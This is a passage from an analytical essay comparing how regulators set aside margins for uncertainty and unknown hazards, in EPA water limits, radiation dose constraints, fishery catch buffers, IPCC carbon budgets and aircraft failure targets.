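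Suppose that each day an adult drinks two litres of water and can safely take in 100 micrograms of a chemical. If water could supply the whole dose, the limit would be 50 micrograms per litre. EPA does not allow water the whole dose. Under the agency's 2000 policy, water's share is normally between 20% and 80%. When good measurements are lacking, the agency sets the share based on what it knows about other sources.

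| What EPA knows about sources other than water | Water's share | Limit in the example (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little to estimate exposure | 20% | 10 |
| Some information, and no significant other source known | 50% | 25 |
| Enough to show that no other source is likely | 80% | 40 |

Here, unlike in the state water plans, EPA or a state withholds more of the safe dose from water when it knows less, and it can release some of that amount by learning more. California's scientists, for example, gave water 30% of the safe dose of nickel instead of the default 20%. They had estimated that water supplied 11% to 17% of people's intake, and that the body absorbs nickel more easily from water than from food.

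Most of what EPA withholds, however, is for known possible sources. When the share is 20%, the other 80% is mainly for food and air. The ceiling of 80% comes closer to a reserve for the unknown, because it applies even when EPA expects no other source. EPA justifies the ceiling, and its general refusal to let known sources use the entire dose, on the grounds that exposure may change unpredictably, the data are often poor, some people take in more than the data suggest, and there may be unknown sources. The 20% left above that ceiling therefore has to cover growth as well as errors in the estimates, differences between people and unknown sources.

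The reserve can also shrink to zero. When EPA has good data and only one regulation applies to the chemical, it may subtract the intake from other known sources and give the remainder to water, up to the ceiling. If food supplies 5 of the 100 micrograms, water gets 80 and 15 stay unassigned. If food supplies 40, water gets 60 and nothing is left. In general, the reserve is 20 micrograms minus the intake from other known sources, with a minimum of zero. So a chemical with many known uses can end up with no reserve, although it seems more likely than most to have an overlooked use. EPA acknowledges that subtraction removes the cushion. When several regulations cover the same chemical, EPA prefers to divide the dose in proportion to each source's present contribution, but those shares also add up to 100%, leaving no reserve unless the ceiling reduces one of them.

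EPA set the 20% floor because it reasons that when water supplies only a small part of the exposure, regulators should cut the larger sources instead of imposing very strict limits on water. That reasoning has nothing to do with ignorance. The real share can be far below the floor. Howd and colleagues cite a calculation that tap water accounted for 3% of city dwellers' exposure to perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. A floor can even push the total over the safe dose. If the safe dose is 100 micrograms, food already supplies 95, and water may add 20, the total is 115. For this reason, EPA refers cases near the limit to its managers for a decision.

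Some people have argued that EPA needs no such reserve because the reference dose is already cautious. EPA answers that this caution covers doubts about how toxic the chemical is, not how many sources a person is exposed to. EPA is right on this narrow point. If the caution is needed to protect people in case the toxicity was underestimated, it can't also make room for an extra source.

These percentages have little evidence behind them. Howd and colleagues, who worked for California's environmental agency, concluded that the 20% default was "based on tradition, not data" and that regulators overused it. In 2003 the World Health Organization generally gave water only 10%, which would halve the limit in the example to 5 micrograms per litre. California sometimes allowed water 100%, as it did for fluoride, when the safe dose came from studies of people whose usual exposure from food and air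 was already reflected in the results.

No one is responsible for protecting the part of the allowed dose that is not assigned to water. Regulators need data to assign more of it to water, but a manufacturer that starts using the chemical in food packaging will use up some of it without asking the officials who set the water limit, and perhaps without knowing that the total is shared.

### Limits for a single source of radiation

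Radiation protection has a more orderly version of this scheme. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations form the basis of most national rules, limits the dose to a member of the public to 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources together. A millisievert measures radiation dose, adjusted for the harm different kinds of radiation do. Each source also has a lower ceiling, called a dose constraint, which its designers must respect from the start. For radioactive waste, the ICRP recommended a constraint of no more than about 0.3 millisieverts a year.

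The other 0.7 millisieverts are for other regulated sources that may expose the same person, now or later. They do not cover natural radiation, which gives the average person about 2.4 millisieverts a year, or medical scans, because the public limit excludes both. A regulator needs no new knowledge to use the remainder and may license a second reactor next to the first, even if engineers have measured the emissions of that type for 40 years. Three sources at the full constraint would give a neighbour 0.9 millisieverts and a fourth would bring the total to 1.2, so the regulator has to keep track of the total or tighten the constraints. There is usually plenty of room, because few people live close to several large sources and operators must also reduce doses as far as is reasonable.

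The ICRP has responded to new findings about the harm from radiation by changing the limits. In 1990, it cut the limit for workers from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20, after new analyses of atomic bomb survivors had raised the estimated cancer risk per unit of dose. An unused part of the public limit could also protect people if the risk had been underestimated. If radiation proved three times as harmful as believed, a single source at 0.3 millisieverts would do about as much harm as regulators had expected from 0.9. A person living near three such sources would not have this protection, because their combined dose would already be 0.9 millisieverts.

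### The same mistake in a risk budget

The chemical plant's known hazards use 80 of its 100 units of risk. If the owner builds a second gas tank with a calculated risk of 15 units, and the regulator takes them from the reserve, only 5 units remain. The budget can then absorb a risk multiplier of at most about 1.05, down from 1.25.

Growth also increases the amount of reserve the plant needs. A second tank brings more pipes, more deliveries and more maintenance, and with them more opportunities for accidents that nobody has listed. If the risk multiplier is 1.2 and stays the same, the true risk was 96 units before the tank, which met the target. Afterwards it is 1.2 × 95, or 114 units. For a multiplier k, the room that is really available for growth is

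G = T/k − C

where T is the total target and C is the calculated risk of everything already in the plant. Here G is 100/1.2 − 80, or about 3.3 units. The other 16.7 units of the reserve have to stay where they are, so the owner can install the tank only after cutting the known risks by nearly 12 units.

The same arithmetic applies when a regulator licenses more aircraft of an approved type, or more AI models of a familiar kind. The regulator can avoid the mistake by listing the 3.3 and the 16.7 units separately, letting applicants compete for the 3.3, and releasing more only with evidence that the multiplier is lower than 1.2.

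## Fisheries: a buffer calculated from how often the science changed its mind

US law requires fishery managers to allow for uncertainty when they set catch limits, much as it requires a margin of safety for polluted lakes. On the west coast, scientists calculate the allowance from how much repeated assessments of the same fish have disagreed. Under the main law, the Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act, eight regional councils manage fishing in federal waters. When Congress renewed the Act in 2006, it required the councils to set an annual catch limit for every stock (a population of fish managed as one unit) in their fisheries.

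### Three limits and the gaps between them

Suppose scientists estimate a stock's overfishing limit at 10,000 tonnes a year. This is the catch that would result from fishing the present stock at the rate expected to give the largest sustainable catch in the long run, and anything above it counts as overfishing. The acceptable biological catch is lower, here 9,560 tonnes. The 440-tonne difference allows for scientific uncertainty, meaning errors in the data and in the estimates drawn from them. The council then sets the annual catch limit, here 9,000 tonnes. It may not exceed the acceptable biological catch, but the council may set it lower to allow for management uncertainty, the chance that boats will catch more than intended, for example because their reports arrive late.

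The overfishing limit corresponds to the total target in the chemical plant's budget, and the 440 and 560 tonnes are reserves with separate purposes. The council divides only the 9,000 tonnes among the fleets. A new boat's share has to come from those, so growth cannot draw on the 440 tonnes as it could on EPA's reserve on the Columbia River. If a fleet exceeds its limit, managers may lower a later limit, as NOAA Fisheries' *Proposed Guam Bottomfish Annual Catch Limit and Accountability Measures* (2026) proposes.

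The gap between the acceptable biological catch and the annual catch limit often has little to do with uncertainty. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) lists the limits that the Pacific Fishery Management Council adopted for 2011 for fish off Washington, Oregon and California. The acceptable catch of canary rockfish was 96% of the overfishing limit, but the annual catch limit was only 17%, because the stock was depleted and the council wanted it to recover. For petrale sole, both figures were 96%. For both fish, only the 4% between the overfishing limit and the acceptable catch was an allowance for scientific uncertainty.

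### The Pacific council's formula

The Pacific council calculates that allowance, which it calls a buffer, with one equation:

acceptable biological catch = overfishing limit × exp(σ × z)

Sigma (σ) measures how uncertain the overfishing limit is, as a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. With a σ of 0.36, the true limit has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 70% and 143% of the calculated one. The other input, z, comes from the probability of overfishing that the council will accept. It is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so z is −0.126 for 45% and −0.253 for 40%. At 50%, z is zero and there is no cut, however large σ is.

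The equation follows from an assumption about errors. If the true limit equals the calculated limit multiplied by exp(σZ), where Z varies randomly along a standard bell curve, then the true limit falls below the acceptable catch exactly as often as the council has agreed to accept. For a calculated limit of 10,000 tonnes, the acceptable catches are:

| σ | 45% chance of overfishing | 40% chance | 5% chance |
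|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 9,560 | 9,130 | 5,530 |
| 0.50 | 9,390 | 8,810 | 4,390 |
| 0.72 | 9,130 | 8,330 | 3,060 |
| 1.44 | 8,340 | 6,940 | 940 |

In 2010 the council accepted a 45% chance of overfishing for its best-studied stocks. With σ at 0.36, this gave a buffer of 4.4%. A 40% chance would have required a buffer of about 9%, and a 5% chance a buffer of 45%. The buffer is small mainly because the council accepts nearly even odds of overfishing. At those odds, doubling σ to 0.72 raises the buffer only to 8.7%.

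By this measure the fishery has less protection than the imaginary lake, where a 10% margin left a 36% to 39% chance of breaking the standard. But the council has published the probability it accepts, while officials who choose a customary 10% margin have not. Ralston and colleagues also value the division of labour, in which scientists determine σ and council members choose the acceptable probability. A fisherman who thinks the buffer is too large can therefore see whether to dispute σ with the scientists or the probability with the council.

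### Measuring ignorance by disagreement

A stock assessment estimates the size of a fish stock in each past year as well as its size now. Two assessments made ten years apart will therefore both contain a figure for, say, 1995, and the figures usually differ. Ralston and colleagues used these differences to estimate σ. They collected 81 assessments of 17 well-studied stocks and took up to 20 years of estimates for each stock. For each year they averaged the logarithms of the estimates, then calculated the standard deviation around those averages. For example, if three assessments put the stock in 1995 at 80,000, 100,000 and 125,000 tonnes, σ for that year is 0.22.

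Across all 17 stocks, σ was 0.36, equivalent to a typical variation of 37%. The error calculated within each model averaged only 18%. That calculation assumes that the model's structure is correct, and so are any quantities the analysts fixed in advance, such as the share of fish that die each year from natural causes. When the next team changed the structure or the fixed quantities, the estimate moved about twice as far as the error calculated within the model would suggest.

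Assessments of Pacific whiting have differed widely, even though the fish is valuable and scientists study it almost every year. Fifteen assessments over 18 years put the 1985 spawning stock at between 1.2 million and 5.9 million tonnes, a fivefold range. Those estimates fall outside the 20 years used to calculate σ, and whiting's σ was 0.29, lower than for most other stocks.

The deep-water shortspine thornyhead had by far the largest σ, 0.92, although its latest model reported an error of only 9%, as low as any in the study. Much of the disagreement arose in 2005, when new information indicated that fishing gear catches medium-sized thornyheads more readily than the largest ones. If large fish escape the nets, they can be missing from the catch but still alive, so the estimate of the stock changed sharply. The kind of error analysis engineers have proposed for lakes would have missed this.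 Comparing assessments picks up mistaken assumptions that nobody doubted at the time, so the Pacific council's σ is closer to a measure of unknown hazards than anything in the lake programme.

Ralston and colleagues nevertheless call their figure a lower bound. An overfishing limit is roughly the size of the stock multiplied by a sustainable fishing rate, and they measured disagreement only about the size, treating the rate as if it had no error. They also left out errors in forecasting the stock between the assessment and the fishing season, and the effects of climate and other species, which they thought would be difficult to quantify.

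### Why poorly studied stocks can look more certain

Most of the roughly 90 species in the council's groundfish plan did not have even one assessment, let alone several to compare. For stocks with little data, a model's own error estimate can be badly misleading. Analysts who can't estimate a quantity from the data have to assume a fixed value, which adds nothing to the calculated error. If natural deaths could plausibly be 10% or 20% a year and the analyst enters 15%, the error estimate leaves out that uncertainty. With better data, analysts would estimate the death rate and report its uncertainty, so the better-studied stock can end up with the wider error range.

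The Pacific council's scientists avoided this problem by agreeing that σ could not be lower for a stock with less data. They doubled it to 0.72 for moderately studied stocks and quadrupled it to 1.44 for poorly studied ones, and the council generally accepted a 40% chance of overfishing for both. This produces cuts of 17% and 31%. Less-studied stocks surely should have larger buffers, but the sizes of these buffers rest on the scientists' judgment, with no record of repeated assessments to support them.

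### A larger sigma that grows with age

In 2019 the council raised σ for well-studied stocks from 0.36 to 0.50, which increases the buffer from 4.4% to about 6% at the same 45% chance of overfishing. *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management for estimating among-assessment variation* (2019) supports a figure of this size. It measures disagreement about the overfishing limit, which includes the fishing rate that the earlier work left out. Projections over 25 years gave a σ of 0.502 for the overfishing limit, compared with 0.413 for the spawning stock alone. Other reasonable choices, such as a one-year projection or random variation in the number of young fish, gave values for the overfishing limit between 0.436 and 0.562. At a 45% chance of overfishing, these values give a buffer between 5% and 7%.

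An assessment also becomes less reliable as it ages, because nobody has observed how many young fish have joined the stock since. Wetzel and Hamel (2019), in *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments*, estimated how quickly this happens. For each well-studied stock, they ran the accepted model and a pessimistic version, which started with about a third less spawning fish, forward for ten years with the same catches. The gap between the two usually widened, because the same catch takes a larger share of a smaller stock and leaves fewer fish to reproduce.

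For the typical stock, σ grew from 0.36 in the first year to 0.60 in the tenth, and the buffer from 4.4% to about 7%. If a σ of 0.50 grew in the same proportion, the buffer would reach 10%. Among species, uncertainty more than tripled for Dover sole but hardly changed for yelloweye rockfish, and no single biological trait that Wetzel and Hamel tested predicted the difference across all the species. Their proposal gives the council a reason to pay for a new assessment, because fishermen lose some of their catch each year it is delayed. Goddard's mass margins also change with the age of the information, but they shrink as a spacecraft's design matures, whereas a fishery's information becomes outdated unless someone renews it.

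The Mid-Atlantic council also starts from an accepted probability of overfishing, but lowers it when a stock is small. Its scientists normally assign the overfishing limit a coefficient of variation of 60%, 100% or 150%. With an accepted probability of 45%, these would set the acceptable catch about 7%, 10% or 13% below the limit. For many stocks off Alaska, the North Pacific council creates a buffer by using a lower fishing rate for the acceptable catch than for the overfishing limit, but the size of that buffer is not based on measured uncertainty.

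Rules for marine mammals are more cautious. Ralston and colleagues note that the International Whaling Commission's procedure sets the catch near the 40th percentile of the calculated range, while the US rule for accidental deaths of marine mammals starts from the 20th percentile of the latest population estimate. In the Pacific council's formula, a 20% chance with a σ of 0.36 would cut the catch by 26%.

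### Errors that repeated assessments cannot reveal

Disagreement between assessments is a fair measure of ignorance only if the results don't influence which assessments are accepted. A team can run dozens of versions of its model, and it sees the estimated stock before choosing one. Reviewers see the estimate too and can ask for changes. This resembles p-hacking, the practice of trying several statistical analyses and reporting the one that gives a welcome result, and it needn't involve dishonesty. If reviewers examine surprising results more closely than expected ones, the accepted assessments will agree more than the evidence justifies, and σ will be too small. If they tend to favour results that permit larger catches, every overfishing limit will be too high, and σ won't reveal the problem because it measures spread around the average of those same results.

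Ralston and colleagues partly addressed this by excluding routine updates, in which analysts add new data but may change little else, because those would have made the assessments look more consistent than they are. Teams, reviewers and software also changed over the years, so the record does not reflect one group's habits. Assessment teams also have to describe a low and a high alternative to their main model, each with a 25% probability. In three of the nine cases that Ralston and colleagues examined, these alternatives implied more uncertainty than the 37% from comparing assessments, which suggests that 37% is too low for some stocks. However, the alternatives come from the same experts and may share their biases.

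Errors common to all the assessments are harder to deal with, because an error enters σ only after somebody has corrected it in at least one assessment. Repeated assessments reuse much of the same data, and most of those on the west coast used the same modelling software. If a survey net misses half the fish near the seabed and no team corrects for it, every assessment will contain the same mistake and σ will be unaffected. Darkblotched rockfish had the lowest σ of the 17 stocks, 0.10, but that came from only three assessments, two of them by the same scientist. Ralston and colleagues warn against reading such agreement as certainty, and the council applies the pooled figure to every well-studied stock instead of giving a smaller buffer to those whose assessments happen to match. Pooling does not help when the same uncorrected mistake affects all 17 stocks.

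σ could also be too large. Later assessments have more data, so some of the old disagreement may reflect ignorance that scientists have since overcome. When Ralston and colleagues measured the spread around the latest assessment instead of the average, the typical σ fell from 0.34 to 0.31. This small difference seems less serious than the omissions that led them to call the figure a lower bound.

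### Overfishing under the catch limits

The national figures have improved. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* reports that the federal agency knew whether overfishing was occurring for 372 of its 522 stocks and stock groups, and that it was occurring in 23 of those 372, or 6%. The number fell to 15, a record low, in the 2025 report, according to *Number of stocks on NOAA's overfishing list drops to an all-time low* (Cooke, 2026). *Charting the Course on Recreational Fishing Data* (Grimm, 2026) puts the share of stocks free of overfishing at 96%, which must refer to stocks whose status the agency knows.

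These figures look far better than the Pacific council's formula implies. If fleets caught exactly the acceptable amount and the errors followed the bell curve, overfishing would be occurring in about 45% of the council's well-studied stocks each year. A buffer of 4% to 6% can't explain the difference. Some fleets catch less than they are allowed, and some limits are much lower for other reasons, as with canary rockfish. The official list also compares fishing with the estimated limit, since nobody knows the true one. If an assessment puts the limit at 10,000 tonnes when it is really 7,000, a catch of 9,000 counts as safe until a later assessment corrects the mistake.

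Two additions to the 2024 list show how scientific and management errors are discovered. Golden tilefish off the Mid-Atlantic coast was added after a stock assessment found that the harvest rate was too high, and blueline tilefish in the South Atlantic was added because boats had caught too much. Overruns are easier to detect because officials can add up the landings every year. NOAA Fisheries reports that about 91% of stocks stayed within their annual catch limits in 2024. For stocks whose status depends on an assessment, it may take several years to learn whether a limit worked.

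The federal government is now reconsidering the guidance behind these buffers. An April 2025 executive order cited "restrictive catch limits" as a problem, and in September 2026 NOAA Fisheries announced that it would update its national standards to optimize yields, according to SeafoodSource's *NOAA Fisheries announces priorities for restoring American seafood competitiveness*. The review covers four of the ten standards, including the first, on preventing overfishing, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Fisheries Takes A ‘Sharp Turn Away From Science’*. The National Fisheries Institute, an industry group, welcomed the plans as a return to risk-based regulation. Meredith Moore of the environmental group Ocean Conservancy feared the agency would tinker with the definition of overfishing.

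The announcement did not change any buffer, and the Act still requires annual catch limits unless Congress amends it. But a council could meet that requirement and still allow larger catches, without disputing the science, by accepting a higher chance of overfishing. With σ at 0.50, raising the accepted chance from 45% to 49% would shrink the buffer from 6% to about 1%.

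## Carbon budgets: a deduction for feedbacks the climate models leave out

The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before global warming passes a chosen limit. When climate scientists calculate it, they deduct an amount for natural processes missing from their models, such as the release of carbon from thawing Arctic soil. Every tonne the soil releases leaves one tonne less for people to emit. Researchers often propose ways to share the budget among countries, though no authority divides it as a fishery council divides a catch. If a proposal shares out the whole budget, the deduction is the only amount held back.

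### How scientists calculate the budget

The planet warms almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so a limit on warming implies a limit on emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, combines the terms like this:

budget = (limit − warming so far − non-CO₂ warming − warming after emissions stop) ÷ warming per tonne − missing feedbacks

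The limit is usually 1.5°C or 2°C above the average temperature of 1850–1900. Warming so far is the part that people have caused, averaged over a decade to smooth out natural swings. Non-CO₂ warming is the further warming expected from other pollutants, including the heating from methane and the loss of cooling as countries clean up particles that reflect sunlight. Warming after emissions stop is any warming that would follow once carbon dioxide emissions reached net zero. The IPCC's best estimate is zero, with a separate uncertainty range.

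Subtracting these terms from the limit leaves the warming that future carbon dioxide may cause. Dividing that warming by the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide converts it to tonnes. The last term covers feedbacks that the models behind the other terms omit. Feedbacks are natural responses to warming that increase or reduce it.

The budget for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, counted from the start of 2026, works out as follows:

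| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Limit | 1.50°C |
| Warming so far (average for 2016–2025) | −1.24°C |
| Non-CO₂ warming | −0.10°C |
| Warming after emissions stop | 0 |
| Warming left for carbon dioxide | 0.16°C |
| Divided by 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes | 356 billion tonnes |
| Emitted since the middle of that decade | −213 billion tonnes |
| Missing feedbacks | −7 billion tonnes |
| Remaining budget | 136 billion tonnes |

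Unrounded inputs give a slightly lower result, which Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) reports as 130 billion tonnes. Small errors elsewhere can change the budget by more than the deduction for missing feedbacks does. An error of a hundredth of a degree in the estimate of warming so far changes the budget by 22 billion tonnes, three times the deduction.

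### From a round number to a list

In its 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, the IPCC suggested deducting 100 billion tonnes from the carbon budget over the century for feedbacks missing from climate models. Rogelj, who has worked on the IPCC's budgets since the early 2010s, calls this a crude estimate in *A deep dive into the IPCC's updated carbon budget numbers* (2021) and says the IPCC left it out of its main figures for that reason. A government that used the main figures therefore held back nothing for these feedbacks unless it also read the accompanying explanation and made the deduction itself.

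The special report's budget for 1.5°C, counted from the start of 2018, was about 580 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of success and 420 billion for a 66% chance. The deduction would have reduced the first by 17% and the second by 24%. Reserves of these sizes are similar to the one in the chemical plant's budget and could absorb risk multipliers of about 1.2 and 1.3.

In 2021 the IPCC replaced the round number with a sum of estimates for individual feedbacks and included that sum in the main budgets. According to Rogelj, it covered permafrost (ground that stays frozen all year) and many other biological, chemical and atmospheric feedbacks. It came to 26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for each further degree of warming, plus or minus 97 billion. The world was then a little over 0.4°C short of the 1.5°C limit, so the central deduction was about 11 billion tonnes. This was about a ninth of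 the earlier deduction and 2% of the new budget of 500 billion tonnes.

The deduction was so small partly because some feedbacks offset others. The IPCC's average estimate for permafrost alone was 22 billion tonnes of carbon per degree, or about 81 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. For the total to be only 26 billion, the other feedbacks together must have added about 55 billion tonnes back to the budget. If the uncertainty of 97 billion tonnes is one standard deviation of a bell curve, there is a 39% chance that the missing feedbacks make the budget larger. At the chemical plant, by contrast, an accident that nobody has listed can only add to the risk.

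The spread is nearly four times the central value, so a cautious planner would want to deduct more than 26 billion tonnes per degree. The IPCC's probabilities do not account for this spread, because they reflect only uncertainty about the warming per tonne. For 1.5°C, the 2021 budget was 500 billion tonnes for a 50% chance, 400 billion for a 67% chance and 300 billion for an 83% chance. A government that chose the 83% budget held back 200 billion tonnes more than one that chose the 50% budget, but this would help against a missing feedback only if the warming per tonne turned out no higher than expected.

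### Abrupt thaw and fire

The list was also incomplete. Soon after the 2021 report, Woodwell Climate, an American research centre, pointed out in its *Review of permafrost science in IPCC's AR6 WG1* that the permafrost estimate left out abrupt thaw and the effects of fire. In gradual thaw, the layer of soil that thaws each summer gets a little deeper every year. Abrupt thaw happens where the ground contains a lot of ice. When the ice melts, the surface sinks or collapses, which can form lakes and gullies and expose deep carbon within a few years. Fire burns carbon in the soil and also removes the layer that insulates the frozen ground.

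In January 2026, Schädel, Gasser and colleagues, from Woodwell and two other institutions, published *Permafrost and wildfire carbon emissions indicate need for additional action*, which estimates how these processes affect the budget. They used OSCAR, a compact climate model that imitates larger ones. They first ran it without permafrost, then added gradual thaw, abrupt thaw, soil burning and the thaw that follows fire, one after another. Each time, they calculated how much carbon dioxide people could emit from 2025 onward before the modelled temperature reached the limit.

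For fire, they drew on more than 500 measurements of how much underground carbon burns. Global models usually include only the burning of vegetation and litter above ground, although as much as 80% to 90% of the carbon that northern fires release comes from below ground.

| Cut in the budget, billion tonnes of CO₂ | 1.5°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual thaw | 37 | 83 |
| Abrupt thaw | 35 | 72 |
| Fire, including the thaw that follows | 51 | 103 |
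| Total | 124 | 258 |
| Total as a share of the budget without permafrost | 25% | 17% |

Subtracting the 25% and 17% from the IPCC's budgets would count gradual thaw twice, because the budgets already include it. Only abrupt thaw and fire are additional, and they total 87 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 175 billion for 2°C. Schädel and colleagues calculate that deducting these amounts would reduce the IPCC's 2021 budgets by 17% and 13%, respectively.

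These figures are rough, and the total for 1.5°C is uncertain by plus or minus 62 billion tonnes, half its size. For lack of better data, Schädel and colleagues assumed that abrupt thaw speeds up in step with gradual thaw and that the area burned each year grows linearly with temperature. Their model also can't fully separate the carbon that thaws gradually from the carbon that thaws abruptly or after a fire, so it may count some carbon twice. They think any double counting is modest, partly because the model starts with less frozen carbon than the Arctic is believed to hold.

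Estimates vary widely even for gradual thaw, which has been on the list since 2021. In the OSCAR runs, it reduced the 2°C budget by 5% to 6%. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *How Permafrost Thaw Diminishes the Remaining Carbon Budget* describes simulations with a larger model, in which permafrost carbon reduced the 2°C budget by 20% over this century and by 13% over the period to 2300. Those simulations also left out abrupt thaw. The two methods differ in several ways, but a gap this wide suggests that the error in estimating a listed feedback can be as large as the effect of a missing one.

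Adding the 87 billion tonnes for abrupt thaw and fire to the 11 billion that the IPCC deducted in 2021 gives 98 billion, almost exactly the crude figure from 2018. The match is largely luck, because every number involved is uncertain. It also fails for 2°C, where the same sum is about 200 billion tonnes, because the 2018 deduction was flat and did not grow with warming. Still, for the 1.5°C limit, the 2018 guess was closer to the latest estimate than the careful list that replaced it. In the IPCC's list, any process without an estimate effectively counted as zero, whereas the round number had not depended on which processes scientists could already calculate.

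### Unknown hazards or known ones not yet modelled

Abrupt thaw and northern fire were both known hazards when the IPCC set these deductions. *21st-century modeled permafrost carbon emissions accelerated by abrupt thaw beneath lakes* (2018), published two months before the special report, modelled one form of abrupt thaw. It projected that new lakes would be adding 27 million tonnes of methane a year by mid-century if emissions stayed very high, and named gullies, slumping hillsides and collapsing peat as further sources. But in 2018 and 2021 there was no accepted way to put all this into a global model.

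The deduction therefore most closely resembles the margin for underappreciated hazards among the five kinds. It includes nothing for feedbacks that no scientist has thought of.

Fire fits the same description. *Escalating carbon emissions from North American boreal forest wildfires* (2022) put net emissions from fires in Alaska and Canada between 2020 and 2050 at 1.3 to 11.9 billion tonnes, or 0.3% to 3% of the 1.5°C budget, and called this conservative. The 2026 study's estimate of 51 billion tonnes covers the whole far north and includes thaw after fires, so the two are not directly comparable. Scientists knew all along that northern fires release carbon, and the later estimate is larger partly because it counts more of their effects. *Climate impacts from North American boreal forest fires* (2026) still left out abrupt thaw after fires for lack of data and knowledge.

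Models can also include a process but represent it badly. *Projected soil carbon loss with warming in constrained Earth system models* (2024) used long-running laboratory measurements of soil to correct how quickly soil carbon breaks down in the models, and concluded that the remaining carbon budget should be 15% to 66% smaller. If this is right, the correction is larger than those for abrupt thaw and fire combined, and a deduction for missing feedbacks would not have covered it, because the models already included soil carbon.

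The distinction between an unknown hazard and an unmodelled one matters for deciding how large the deduction should be, even though a process that scientists have identified but left at zero uses up the budget just as an unidentified one would. Permafrost specialists could have given a rough range for abrupt thaw in 2021, which would have been better than zero, but nobody could have estimated a feedback that no one had imagined.

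The IPCC's stated spread would have been a reasonable guide to how much to deduct. In the OSCAR runs, abrupt thaw and fire add about 128 billion tonnes per degree, counting only carbon dioxide, which raises the IPCC's central value from 26 billion to 154 billion. A planner who had deducted the central value plus the spread, 123 billion tonnes per degree, would have covered 80% of the higher total without knowing anything about either process.

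### The deduction compared with what is left

The Global Carbon Project, an international network of scientists, published the newest estimate on 10 November 2026. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes. The world is on course to emit 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, so the budget would last about three and a half years at that rate.

The present deduction of 7 billion tonnes is about 5% of that budget, or two months of emissions. The 100 billion tonnes suggested in 2018 would take two thirds of it. The 87 billion for abrupt thaw and fire would take 58%, but this probably overstates the problem. Before counting permafrost, the OSCAR runs left room for about 500 billion tonnes from 2025 onward, whereas *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) puts the remaining budget at only 170 billion. A larger budget allows more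 time before warming reaches 1.5°C, so the soil can release more carbon. In the model, abrupt thaw and fire took about 19% of the budget that remained after gradual thaw. The same share of the real budget would be 28 billion tonnes. The missing amount would then be between four and twelve times the present deduction.

Ordinary revisions of well-known terms are just as large. People emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, yet Climate Change Tracker reports that its estimate of the remaining budget for 1.5°C stayed at 130 billion tonnes, because human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected. That revision, which happened to favour a larger budget, was about six times the feedback deduction.

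For an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C, Climate Change Tracker puts the budget at 30 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, less than the world emits in a year. Deducting even the lower figure for abrupt thaw and fire, 28 billion tonnes, would use up nearly all of it. The budget for an even chance is larger, and in 2018 governments could have held back 100 billion tonnes of it and still had more than three quarters left. Holding back the same amount from that budget now would leave little more than a year of emissions.

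## Aviation: one hundred assumed failure conditions

Designers of an airliner must show that any system failure that could kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft, has a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. British regulators arrived at this figure by dividing a risk target equally among an assumed one hundred such failures. An aircraft with fewer than one hundred of them leaves part of the target unused, which can look like a reserve for failures nobody foresaw.

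### From one in a million to one in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States. An appendix to its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the history of the figure. In the 1960s, British officials certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that failures of aircraft systems, such as the flight controls or the electrical supply, caused roughly 10% of these accidents, and concluded that Concorde's systems should cause no more than one severe accident per ten million flight hours.

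At first the officials applied this limit to the sum of all catastrophic failure conditions. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that follows from one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud. It is catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Checking the sum meant analysing every hazard, which the FAA describes as "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". The officials therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than one hundred catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share:

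10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. *System Design and Analysis*, older European guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities, acknowledges that the number one hundred is arbitrary. It explains that without the number, nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the target until someone had analysed all its systems together.

*Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) gives a different history. It puts the accident rate in the 1970s at about four per million hours, with systems causing 10% of accidents, and says regulators tightened the resulting rate of four per ten million hours to one per ten million. The target would therefore have required a fourfold improvement, whereas in the FAA's version it only kept new aircraft from doing worse than existing ones. The FAA's dates fit better, since work on Concorde's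 standard began in the 1960s. Nobody counted the catastrophic conditions on a real aircraft in either version.

### Slack that nobody adds up

The target for all causes is 1,000 accidents per billion flight hours. Causes other than aircraft systems account for 900 and systems for 100, one for each assumed failure condition. These allocations use up the whole target, so the reserve is zero.

Any slack has to come from a difference between the assumed hundred conditions and the number that engineers identify on a particular aircraft.

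| Catastrophic conditions identified | Total with each at 1 unit | Budget of 100 units for systems | Total with each at 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 40% unspent | 180 |
| 100 | 100 | fully spent | 300 |
| 150 | 150 | overspent by half | 450 |

The last column matters because the FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion. With 60 conditions at 1 unit each, the risk could be multiplied by about 1.7 before exceeding the systems budget. At 3 units each, the same 60 conditions would exceed the budget by 80%. But many conditions may be far below the limit. At a tenth of a unit each, 150 conditions would use only 15 of the 100 units.

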